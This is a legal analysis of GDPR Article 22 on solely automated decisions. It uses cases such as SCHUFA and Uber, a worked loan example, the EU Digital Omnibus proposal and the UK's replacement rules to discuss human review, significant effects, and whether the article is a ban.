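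The Amsterdam court expected Uber to substantiate its claim of human review, whereas the BGH in the SCHUFA cases put a light initial burden on the claimants. The Dutch approach suits the question of human review better, because a driver in London cannot know what two employees in Kraków did with his file.

WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case lists requests for information about a fraud probability score, an earning profile and the allocation of rides. The legal question was whether the decisions affected drivers seriously enough, so the Ola judgment is less useful for deciding what counts as review. The Uber drivers won their case, but the EU agency Eurofound reports that a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling and owed €584,000 in penalty payments.

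### Do reviewers correct the software?

Even a careful record of reviews does not prove that the reviews catch mistakes. In its paper on human oversight, the EDPS (2025) cautioned that adding a person to the procedure is not enough. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's result over one's own judgement or other evidence.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, reports the most relevant experiment for banks and employers. About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants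 put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different ethnic groups at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Some were still influenced by the recommendations even though they had a low opinion of them.

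Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports more encouraging results from three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, since people can defer too much to both.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied real decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff at an American child-protection hotline saw a computed risk score for each report, and a technical fault had made some scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. They had their own information from the calls and case records. That may explain why the results differed from those of the experiments,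 in which participants knew little beyond what the researchers showed them, and it supports the regulators' insistence on information that the software did not use.

The legal test does not directly measure whether reviewers catch the software's errors. If a bank gives its loan officers authority, information and twenty minutes per file, its refusals can fall outside Article 22 even if the officers still repeat most of those errors. Applicants then have neither an effective reviewer nor the safeguards of Article 22(3). This is a reason to consider error detection as well as job descriptions when deciding whether a review is meaningful.

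### Procedures with several stages

So far there has been one result and one reviewer. Many organisations instead let software deal with the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to staff. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified five complications that arise when such a procedure meets Article 22:

- Human review may be adequate overall and still miss some people entirely.
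- It can be unclear which stage contains the decision.
- An early stage may be capable of affecting people seriously but do so only for some of them, and Article 22 does not specify whether the possibility is enough.
- An automated stage may rule out certain outcomes before a person sees the case.
- Attention to the final stage may distract from the importance of earlier ones.

In her Jotwell review of the article, Mireille Hildebrandt considered the last complication perhaps the most significant. She gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay and fixes the terms of an insurance policy or a loan, which an employee may then approve. The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment has since dealt with part of the problem.

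Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic procedures. The 2024 advice of the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on the processing of tax returns is a test of that prediction. Software selects some returns for a manual check and issues the assessments for the rest automatically. The authority considered each stage separately and found that the selection is itself an automated decision based on profiling. This decision covers everyone, because the software also profiles people whose returns it rates as low-risk. An assessment issued without a check is solely automated and has legal effect. An assessment that an official issues after a proper check generally falls outside Article 22.

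The authority accepted the automatic assessments because Dutch law allows public bodies to take automated decisions that do not rest on profiling. In its view, the software uses the profile only to decide who gets checked, and then calculates the tax from the return and the statutory rates. These stages are fairly easy to separate here, but much harder at a bank, where the same score determines both who sees an employee and who gets a loan.

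An early stage may also have serious consequences, whatever an official does later. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records to find people likely to be committing benefit fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report about someone significantly affected that person, but left open whether the report met the full definition of an automated decision. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), was stricter in a letter of 8 August 2025 about risk selection, requiring that any significant consequences of being selected begin only after meaningful human intervention.

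### An example with 1,000 loan applications

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications in a month. Its software decides 900 of them by comparing each application's score with two thresholds, and a clerk decides the remaining 100.

| Score | Applications | Who decides | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 per cent or more | 600 | Software approves | Yes |
| From 88 to below 94 per cent | 100 | Clerk | Depends on the review |
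| Below 88 per cent | 300 | Software refuses | Yes |

The 600 approvals and the 300 refusals all count as solely automated, since "solely" describes how the bank decided, whatever the outcome. This is true even though the bank's managers chose the thresholds, because they were setting a policy and nobody considered the individual applicants. People choose the rules for every program, so if that were enough human involvement, no decision would ever be solely automated.

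The applicant with a score of 91 per cent would now go to the clerk. If the clerk has twenty minutes for her file, sees her account statements and can approve the loan without anyone else's approval, the decision is not solely automated. The bank's case is stronger if the clerk departs from the software's suggestion in, say, 23 of the 100 files. The other 900 decisions that month are solely automated.

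If the clerk has two minutes per file, sees only the score and the suggestion, and always follows the suggestion, the number of solely automated decisions rises to 1,000. If the clerk studies 60 files properly and confirms the other 40 in a batch, the number is 940. Article 22 protects each data subject individually, so properly reviewing 60 files does not make up for the lack of review in the other 40, or in the 900 that the clerk never received.

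The thresholds also prevent the clerk from seeing some of the worst errors. For example, SCHUFA's records may still show a debt that an applicant has paid off. If the mistake lowers his score from 95 to 90 per cent, the clerk may notice it when checking his account statements, but if it lowers the score to 80 per cent, the software refuses him without anyone checking. The bank could reduce the problem by sending the clerk a random sample of the 300 low-scoring applications before refusing them. Only the sampled cases would then fall outside Article 22, but they would help the bank estimate how many mistakes there are among the rest.

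Recruitment often follows the same pattern, as when a recruiter reads only the first twenty of 300 job applications. The EDPB has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same subject in parallel. Employers who say a person looks at every application should expect authorities to ask for records of this.

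## When an effect is legal or similarly significant

Software makes many decisions about people without employee involvement, such as which emails go to a spam folder or which film a streaming service suggests. Article 22 covers such a decision only if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR defines neither term.

A legal effect is a change in someone's legal status or rights, including rights under a contract. Any such change is enough, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The regulators' guidelines on Article 22 give the examples of cancelling a contract, granting or denying child benefit, and refusing someone entry to a country.

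A similarly significant effect doesn't change the person's legal rights but affects their life about as seriously as a legal effect would. The refused loan is the standard example. The woman had no right to the €5,000 before she applied, so the refusal takes no right from her, but she still has to manage without the money. Rejection in online recruiting, the other example in recital 71, is similar because hardly anybody has a right to be hired.

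In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a decisive credit score has a significant effect "at the very least". This left open whether refusing a contract could also have a legal effect. The distinction rarely matters in practice because Article 22 applies to both kinds of effect.

The guidelines treat an effect as significant if the decision has the potential to

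- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices,
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on them, or
- in extreme cases, exclude people or discriminate against them.

The first factor is circular because it explains "significant" by "significantly". Duration and exclusion are more useful because a court can check them. The word "similarly", which was not in the 1995 directive, also helps a little. Under the guidelines, it means that the effect must be comparable in weight to a legal one, such as losing a housing benefit.

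### The typical person or this person

Article 22(1) refers to a decision that significantly affects "him or her", which suggests that significance depends on the person concerned. A €40 charge that a well-paid engineer hardly notices can leave a student short of food money for a week. The guidelines also warn that processing with little impact on most people can seriously affect minorities or vulnerable adults. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, Britain's data-protection authority, the ICO, likewise considers that significance depends on context and can differ between individuals. The comparison is limited because the ICO's text is a draft and, as Rijo notes, the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules in February 2026.

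The main argument for judging an effect by its impact on a typical person is practical. A company has to know whether Article 22 applies before it starts using its software, and an online shop cannot know that a customer's fridge broke down yesterday. The examples in recital 71 are also general. They cover every automatic refusal of an online loan application, even if the applicant is wealthy and gets the money from another bank the same afternoon.

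In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU looked at what banks usually do with a low score. It did not consider what OQ wanted the loan for or whether she found another lender. This supports judging significance by the effect on a typical person rather than on the individual concerned, but the question remains open because nobody had put it to the court.

A workable compromise is to judge the effect by how it would affect a typical person in the group concerned, while also considering what the company knows about the individual. A lender that targets advertisements at people it has classed as heavily indebted could not then argue that most people would ignore the advertisements.

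### What happened or what could happen

The guidelines refer to a decision's "potential" to affect someone, but German and Austrian courts have repeatedly held that a possible effect is not enough. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (OLG Nürnberg, 2025), the Nuremberg appeal court required more than an abstract danger that a score might influence a third party. The Munich appeal court said in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 25.02.2025* (OLG München, 2025) that a score no third party ever sees has no adverse effect. Even the Bayreuth court, which was generous to claimants on proof, wrote in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025) that SCHUFA may calculate scores as it pleases until it sends one to a customer for whose decision the score matters.

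An Austrian case shows the difference most clearly. In April 2021, a man asked a credit agency for information about his data. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier, and such companies could use a poor score to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court considered this sufficient because the score was generally a decisive factor. The agency appealed, asking whether it was enough that the score might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some point". On 11 June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set the judgment aside because the lower court had not established whether the company had taken any decision about the man or how such a decision had affected him.

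These rulings conflict with the guidelines less than they seem to, because the courts asked whether a decision had been made at all, while the guidelines address how serious a decision is. It makes sense to require an actual decision and then judge its seriousness by the usual consequences of such decisions. A refused applicant would have to identify the refusal, but not prove that it kept her from getting a car or a job. The SCHUFA judgment fits this approach, although the CJEU has not expressly adopted it.

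The requirement of a real decision suits lawsuits about past events, but it cannot work the same way when an authority examines a bank's new lending software before launch, because the authority can then assess only future refusals.

### From a refused loan to an advertisement

#### Refused contracts

Refusing a loan clearly has a legal or similarly significant effect, even if the sum is small. The claimant in Bayreuth had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. The court found that the refusals met this condition and ordered SCHUFA to explain the scores and pay her €3,000 for non-material damage.

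Much less money was at stake in case C-203/22, which the CJEU decided on 27 February 2025. According to a summary by Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC, 2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation that allowed her to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment is only indirect authority on how serious an effect must be, because the dispute was about the explanation. But the ruling would be hard to understand if €10 a month were too little for Article 22 to apply. Exclusion from a service that people need seems to matter more than its price.

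The Austrian data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), considered a refused energy contract after a complaint of 29 August 2024 against the credit agency KSV1870 and the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the supplier confirmed the online application, then rejected it within about a minute. According to noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that brought the complaint, the authority found the scoring unlawful and prohibited KSV1870 from carrying out such checks on the complainant without consent.

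#### No payment by invoice

A shop that refuses payment by invoice still sells the goods. The customer loses some convenience and security, because an invoice lets them pay after the goods arrive and without disclosing card details (Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, 2026).

The damage can be limited, as in a complaint against Amazon that noyb (2021) supported. A customer who needed a printer and three books could not get his order through, so he ordered them again on 24 February 2021 and paid by direct debit without trouble. Two days later, Amazon cancelled the first order, giving the reason "payment refused".

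An Austrian credit agency argued in *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2024) that steering customers towards particular payment methods causes them no significant disadvantage. The court did not decide the point because it suspended the case pending the CJEU's judgment in C-203/22. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not decide it in the mail-order case either.

The agency is probably right about most purchases by invoice. Being refused invoice payment for a €35 pair of trousers has a minor effect on a customer who can pay by card and receive them on the same day. The effect is more serious for someone who has no card, or who needs a washing machine and cannot pay for it until the end of the month. A shop that lets a customer pay €600 in instalments over a year is lending money, so automatically refusing instalments comes close to the refused loan in recital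 71.

#### A higher price

People with poor credit scores may also have to pay more for energy, according to *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, a position paper by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Whether a higher price falls under Article 22 depends first on whether a contract already exists. If a supplier's software raises the price for an existing customer, it changes what the customer owes, which is a legal effect. A new customer has no right to a particular price, so a higher one falls under Article 22 only if its effect is similarly significant.

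For personalised prices, the guidelines give the example of a price so high that it effectively bars someone from certain goods or services. An online shop that charges one visitor €129 for headphones and another €119 is far below that level. However, a price should not have to exclude people to count as significant. A household charged €400 a year more for electricity will hardly go without it, but will have less money for other things every month. The CJEU has not ruled on personalised prices, and the same uncertainty affects insurance premiums.

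#### Targeted advertising

Most advertising does not have a legal or similarly significant effect. The guidelines give the example of an advertisement for a mainstream fashion shop that software shows to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region, and conclude that it will typically not affect them significantly.

Whether a targeted advertisement has a similarly significant effect can depend on how closely the advertiser tracks people across websites and devices, what those people expect, how the advertisement reaches them, and whether it exploits a known weakness. The guidelines give the example of someone in financial difficulties who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, accepts some of the offers and gets further into debt. This example sets a fairly high bar, because the harm occurs only if the person signs a contract. The case for a significant effect is arguably stronger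 when software withholds an advertisement. A 55-year-old woman who never sees a vacancy because the software shows it only to younger people loses the chance to apply without knowing it.

#### A deduction from pay and a blocked account

Suppose a delivery company's software deducts €5 from a courier's pay for a late delivery. The sum is smaller than in any of the cases above, but it reduces what the courier can claim under the contract. If any change in legal position is enough, the deduction has a legal effect regardless of the amount.

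The opposing view relies on a remark in the guidelines that Article 22 covers only effects with a serious impact. The article's wording gives this view little support, because "significantly" qualifies only the non-legal effects. "Similarly" does imply that legal effects are significant too, but perhaps only because the legislature regarded them as serious by nature.

The same reasoning applies to the bank customer whose account the software freezes for four days. The customer cannot exercise the contractual right to use the money, so there is a legal effect whether or not rent is due. The Dutch authority's treatment of Uber's temporary deactivations supports this view. Taken literally, though, the argument would also cover a streaming service that locks a subscriber out for ten minutes after three wrong passwords, which nobody can have intended. Some minimum seems sensible even for legal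 effects, as long as it is low enough that deductions from pay and frozen bank accounts are still covered. The CJEU has not ruled on what that minimum is.

### Decisions that grant the request

The bank with 1,000 loan applications approved 600 of them without human involvement. If these approvals are Article 22 decisions, the bank needs an exception for them as well as for its automatic refusals.

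Common sense suggests that Article 22 does not cover favourable decisions. Somebody who has received the loan she asked for has no reason to demand a human reviewer or contest the result, and the CJEU described the article's purpose as protection against risks such as errors and discrimination. The German wording supports the same reading. Where the English text says that a decision "affects" the person, the German uses *beeinträchtigt*, which normally means to affect for the worse. The LG Bayreuth's judgment is also consistent with this view. The court required a specific refusal, and its list of scores that SCHUFA had to explain omits an enquiry from a newspaper publisher whose subscription the claimant still had.

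Until May 2018, § 6a(2) of the old BDSG expressly exempted an automated decision from the ban if it concerned a contract or another legal relationship and granted the person's request. Supporters of an exemption today can argue that this provision only clarified that the ban did not cover approvals, and that the same holds without it. It is at least as plausible that the German parliament included the exemption because the ban would otherwise have covered approvals. The EU legislature knew the exemption from the 1995 directive but left it out of the GDPR.

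The text of Article 22 supports the second reading in several ways:

- An approved loan has a plain legal effect, since it gives the applicant a right to the money and a duty to repay it. The word *beeinträchtigt* does not help here, because it belongs only to the non-legal effects.
- The EU's data-protection directive for law enforcement, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, refers to an "adverse legal effect". Article 22 does not contain the word "adverse".
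- Article 22(2)(a) makes an exception for decisions necessary for entering into a contract. It would be odd to write this if the article covered only refusals to enter into one.

German law still treats approvals as covered by Article 22. Domurath and Neubeck (2018), in *Verbraucher-Scoring aus Sicht des Datenschutzrechts*, describe § 37 BDSG as an exception to the ban that includes granted requests under insurance contracts. Such an exception would be pointless if the ban did not cover granted requests. The German parliament's research service also considers it obvious that automated tax assessments have a legal effect, and it does not distinguish refunds from demands. Neither view binds the CJEU, but together with the wording they make the case for covering approvals stronger than the case against. It is less clear whether Article 22 covers favourable decisions without a legal effect. An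 automated invitation to a job interview, for example, creates no right to the job, and the German wording would probably leave it outside Article 22.

A bank can also grant a request on poor terms. Suppose the woman applies for €5,000 over four years after seeing an advertised interest rate of 6 per cent, and the software approves the loan at 11 per cent because of her score. She would pay about €129 a month instead of €117, or roughly €570 more in total. The bank can say that it granted her request if the form asked only how much she wanted to borrow, but not if she applied for the loan at 6 per cent. Under an exemption like the one in § 6a, the wording of the bank's form could therefore determine whether the ban applied. The same problem arises if the bank lends her €3,000 instead of €5,000, because it has also refused her €2,000.

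The CJEU has not decided whether Article 22 covers favourable decisions. Its answer in the SCHUFA case refers to a third party that draws strongly on a score "to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship", and a bank establishes a contract when it approves a loan. But the facts and reasoning concerned refusals, so the phrase is only weak support for including approvals. Until the court rules on this, a bank that automates its approvals would be wise to make sure that one of the exceptions covers them.

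## Whether Article 22 is a ban or a right to object

A bank needs an exception for its automatic loan decisions only if Article 22(1) prohibits them. The paragraph gives people "the right not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean that a company may not make them, or that it may make them until somebody objects. The CJEU adopted the first reading in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. Two years later, the European Commission proposed new wording for the paragraph, but it is not yet law.

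### What the two readings mean for someone who never complains

Suppose none of the exceptions covers the 300 loan applications that the bank's software refused in one month. If Article 22(1) is a ban, all 300 refusals are unlawful from the start. The data-protection authority can then fine the bank even if no applicant complains. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) point out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that it can do so even if the automation harmed nobody.

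If Article 22(1) is only a right to object, the bank may let the software decide, as long as it has staff who can take over when an applicant objects. If six of the 300 object, an employee has to decide those six applications, and the other 294 refusals stand. The bank breaks the law only if it ignores an objection. According to PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, people would have to exercise the right under the general procedure in Article 12 of the GDPR. That procedure normally gives the controller a month to respond, which can be too late for an applicant who needs the money this week.

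Whether Article 22 is a ban or a right to object makes little difference if the contract or consent exception applies, because the automated refusal is lawful either way and the applicant can ask for human intervention under Article 22(3). The dispute therefore matters most for companies without an exception and for people who do not know that they could object. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* bases the case for a ban on the concern that companies could otherwise rely on people not knowing their right or not enforcing it.

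### Arguments from the text

The wording supports reading Article 22 as a right, since the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions quoted by Thouvenin and colleagues all use that word. So does its place in Chapter III of the GDPR, headed "Rights of the data subject". A ban would fit better in Chapter II, after the ban on processing special-category data in Article 9. Europe's data-protection authorities, who read Article 22 as a ban, reply in the WP251 guidelines that Chapter III also contains duties that controllers must fulfil without being asked, such as informing people about the processing. Thouvenin and colleagues find this unconvincing, because those duties help people use their rights and a ban does not.

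Both sides also rely on the data-protection directive for law enforcement. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. Some scholars conclude that Article 22 must be a ban too, so that the two laws are consistent. Thouvenin and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, since the legislature evidently knew how to write a ban and chose other words for the GDPR. But recital 38 of the directive describes the same ban as a "right not to be subject to a decision", so the phrase can also describe a ban in the GDPR. This considerably weakens their argument from the wording, though they mention the recital only in a footnote.

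The consent exception is the best textual argument for a ban. A mere right to object would not need this exception, because people who are happy with an automated decision could simply not object. Thouvenin and colleagues call this a powerful argument, although they read Article 22 as a right to object. Consent could still serve to stop people from objecting once they see an unwelcome result, but Article 22(3) would entitle them to human intervention anyway, so the exception would achieve very little.

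The best textual argument against reading Article 22 as a ban comes from the duties to inform. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to tell people about automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". Thouvenin and colleagues consider it pointless to make a company announce something it is forbidden to do. Supporters of the ban reading reply that the duty concerns only decisions covered by an exception. Thouvenin and colleagues answer that the legislature should then have referred to paragraph 2, and that people who have consented must already have been informed. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but paragraph 1 describes the decisions in question, so the reference may only serve to identify them.

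Two further points support the ban:

- Article 21 already contains a right to object to certain processing, and Article 21(4) requires controllers to draw people's attention to it explicitly. Article 22 has no such requirement. The WP251 guidelines take this as a sign that people do not have to do anything to be protected.
- Article 22(4) restricts the use of special-category data only in decisions that fall under an exception. If paragraph 1 were merely a right, a company without an exception would escape this restriction until somebody objected, while a company with an exception would have to comply with it. Article 9 would still apply to both, but it would be strange to treat the company with the weaker legal position more leniently.

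### What the drafting history shows

Article 15 of the 1995 directive was also worded as a right, and the member states implemented it differently. Germany, Austria, Belgium and Finland turned it into a ban, the United Kingdom gave people a right to object, and Italy combined the two. This may explain why lawyers from different countries read Article 22 differently, but it does not show which reading is correct, because a directive leaves member states some freedom in how they implement it.

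The drafts of the GDPR are not much clearer. The Commission's 2012 proposal dealt with "measures based on profiling". The European Parliament changed this in 2014 to a right to object to profiling, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, later returned to a rule on automated decisions modelled on the 1995 directive. Some supporters of a ban think it important that the word "object" disappeared, but this seems just as likely to have happened because the Council replaced Parliament's whole version.

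Tosoni's *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021) makes the most detailed case for a right to object and relies heavily on this history. Thouvenin and colleagues agree with his conclusion but find the history inconclusive. The return to the 1995 model suggests a right to object, but the new consent exception may show that the legislature wanted to move away from that model.

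### Does the purpose of the rule require a ban?

Thouvenin and colleagues consider four reasons for regulating automated decisions and conclude that none of them requires a ban:

- **Human dignity.** If people should not be mere objects of a machine's decision, a right lets them choose between a machine and a human.
- **Quality.** Software no longer generally decides worse than humans, who tire and have biases of their own.
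- **Fairness.** Human decisions can discriminate too, and anti-discrimination law applies to both.
- **Transparency.** Duties to explain automated decisions make sense only if such decisions are allowed.

The argument from dignity works only for people who know that they have a choice. If most of the 294 applicants who did not object had never heard of Article 22, they did not choose to have a machine decide. The other three arguments are good ones against banning every automated decision, but nobody reads Article 22 that way, since even on the strict reading paragraph 2 allows these decisions for contracts, under a law or with consent.

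Thouvenin and colleagues give the most weight to the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2022. They thought it would be incoherent for the GDPR to prohibit what the AI Act allowed. The draft permitted most AI systems and set conditions for risky ones, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The final Act of 2024 largely removes their argument, because its Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected. A bank can therefore comply with every requirement of the AI Act and still need an exception under Article 22 GDPR.

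### The CJEU's answer

Courts had called Article 22(1) a ban before the SCHUFA judgment. Thouvenin and colleagues found one such ruling from Austria and two from the Netherlands, but none of the three courts explained why.

The CJEU gave only slightly more explanation. Following its Advocate General, it held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" and that a person does not need to invoke a breach individually. It added that a solely automated decision is allowed only in the cases listed in paragraph 2. "In principle" thus refers to these exceptions, and the ban applies in full outside them. The court did not discuss the chapter heading or the duties to inform.

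The CJEU's remark that Article 22 is a ban is more than incidental, although the Wiesbaden court had asked only about the word "decision". The judges used the ban in their argument about the gap in protection, and national courts follow the CJEU's reasoning as well as its formal answer. For a bank or an authority, the question has been settled since December 2023, even if the academic arguments for a right to object are better than one would guess from the judgment, which does not discuss them.

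Because Article 22 is a ban, an authority can act against a bank's lending software without waiting for a refused applicant to object. The ban does not change what claimants have to prove against SCHUFA.

### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. It would change paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 22 in two ways.

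The first change would remove the words "right not to be subject to" a decision. Instead, a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect could be based solely on automated processing only under one of the existing exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent. This would change the tone more than the substance. A rule that allows something only under certain conditions prohibits it otherwise, so the new wording would confirm the CJEU's reading. But people would lose the sentence that describes the protection as their own right, which they can now quote to a bank.

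The second change, to the contract exception, would matter more in practice. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could take the same decision. According to Recital 38 of the proposal, this possibility "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one.

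The bank could then automate all 1,000 of its loan decisions, even though its clerk could read the applications. The decision itself would still have to be necessary for the contract, as deciding whether an applicant can repay is for a loan. Deciding which customers are likely to divorce would not qualify. The Commission's own guidance for businesses defines "necessary" more strictly than the proposal does.

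#### Arguments for and against

The Commission gives legal certainty as its reason and maintains that the package as a whole is not intended to weaken protection. Business associations support the package because they regard the EU's digital rules as overlapping and sometimes contradictory. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, they argue that such rules create unnecessary costs and hamper innovation, and they urge the member states not to dilute the proposal. Their concern is reasonable in the case of Article 22, because a bank that offers loans within seconds cannot have an employee read each application, and under the present text it cannot be sure that the contract exception covers its service.

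The digital-rights network EDRi opposed the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected mainly to a narrower definition of personal data. He also demanded that any change to the GDPR "actually clarify obligations" and maintain a high level of protection. The passage on contracts would clarify what the bank may do, but it would hardly maintain a high level of protection, because it would remove a limit that protects applicants.

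### The proposal in the Council and Parliament

The member states began to change the text early, with a first compromise draft dated 20 February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026)). In March, EDRi welcomed that the draft appeared to drop the changes to the "architecture of Article 22" (*Assessment of the first draft* (2026)).

The relief may have been premature. Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's draft mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again begins with the data subject's right not to be subject to an automated decision. But it keeps the Commission's explanation that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could take the decision, which is the part of the proposal that would help banks most.

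The explanation's effect depends on whether Article 22 itself contains matching words, since a recital cannot override the article. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council's compromise on similar grounds, because much of what remained of the reforms had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. A favourable recital would help a bank but still leave it with some risk of losing in court.

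The governments' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but adopted a negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, two weeks later. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the late changes included stronger protection for trade secrets and a duty for the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. White's account of the mandate covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The June draft shows where the governments were heading on automated decisions, but the October mandate may be worded differently.

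Negotiations on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which it did not have on 25 October. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. The report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from the civil liberties committee's earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. The privacy organisation noyb analysed them for its *Ranking* (2026) and, as Rijo notes, rated 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy.

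In March, the heads of state and government called for agreement on the package by the end of 2026. Parliament had no position in late October, so that deadline looked very ambitious. Until the EU adopts a new text, the present Article 22 applies, including the ban as the CJEU understands it.

### The United Kingdom's general permission

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. After leaving the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which permit most solely automated decisions if the controller provides safeguards.

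Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. These conditions are much the same as in the EU, but meeting them no longer triggers a general ban.

Article 22B keeps a ban on automating significant decisions that use special-category data. A controller may automate these only with the person's explicit consent, or if there is both a basis for the decision in a contract or law and a substantial public interest. The article also bans automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis in British law for purposes such as preventing crime.

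The safeguards in Article 22C require the controller to give people information about the decisions taken about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest those decisions.

A British bank's software could refuse the woman with the score of 91 per cent without the bank having to show that automation was necessary or that she had consented. The bank would still need an ordinary legal basis for using her data. It would have to inform her about the decision, and she could then demand that an employee review it. She could not insist on a human decision from the outset, so the British rules also differ from the right to object that Tosoni and Thouvenin and colleagues find in the EU's text.

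If someone never complains, the refusal is lawful under the British rules and stands, much as it would if she had only a right to object. Her main protection is the duty to inform her, which at least reduces the risk that she stays silent because she does not know that software made the decision.

Article 22D lets the UK government specify by regulations which cases count as having meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. Ministers can therefore widen or narrow the rules without a new Act, but Parliament must approve the regulations.

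## The three exceptions and the room left to national law

A company may let software alone take an Article 22 decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The law firm Heuking (2026) says these exceptions to the ban are interpreted narrowly. The bank in the loan case would probably prefer to rely on the contract exception, because it could then automate every decision without asking applicants for consent.

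### Is an instant loan decision necessary?

The GDPR does not define "necessary", but the CJEU interpreted it on 4 July 2023 in case C-252/21, which concerned Facebook's owner Meta. A company has to show that the processing is objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to the contract, and that there is no workable, less intrusive alternative. Being useful or mentioned in the contract is not enough. The judgment dealt with Article 6(1)(b), the ordinary legal basis for contracts, but the test is unlikely to be less strict under Article 22, which uses the same word.

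A bank can hardly lend €5,000 without checking whether the applicant can repay it, and EU law obliges lenders to check, as the German Bar Association noted in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Anwaltvereins durch den Ausschuss Informationsrecht* (2024). But an employee can do this check, so the bank has to explain why the decision must be automated. It will probably cite speed, volume or price.

Speed makes automation necessary only if the contract would be pointless without it. A customer at a supermarket till cannot wait for a bank employee to approve her card payment, but somebody who borrows €5,000 over four years can usually wait until the next day. If advertising "a decision in ten seconds" were enough, any company could make automation necessary by promising a fast decision.

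The regulators' WP251 guidelines accept that large numbers can make human involvement impractical. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and uses software to draw up a shortlist. The bank could handle its 1,000 applications a month with about two full-time clerks, since at twenty minutes each they take 333 hours. A bank with 100,000 applications a month would need about 200 clerks, but it would also earn interest on many more loans. Volume is therefore a stronger argument for automation when thousands of people apply for a single contract.

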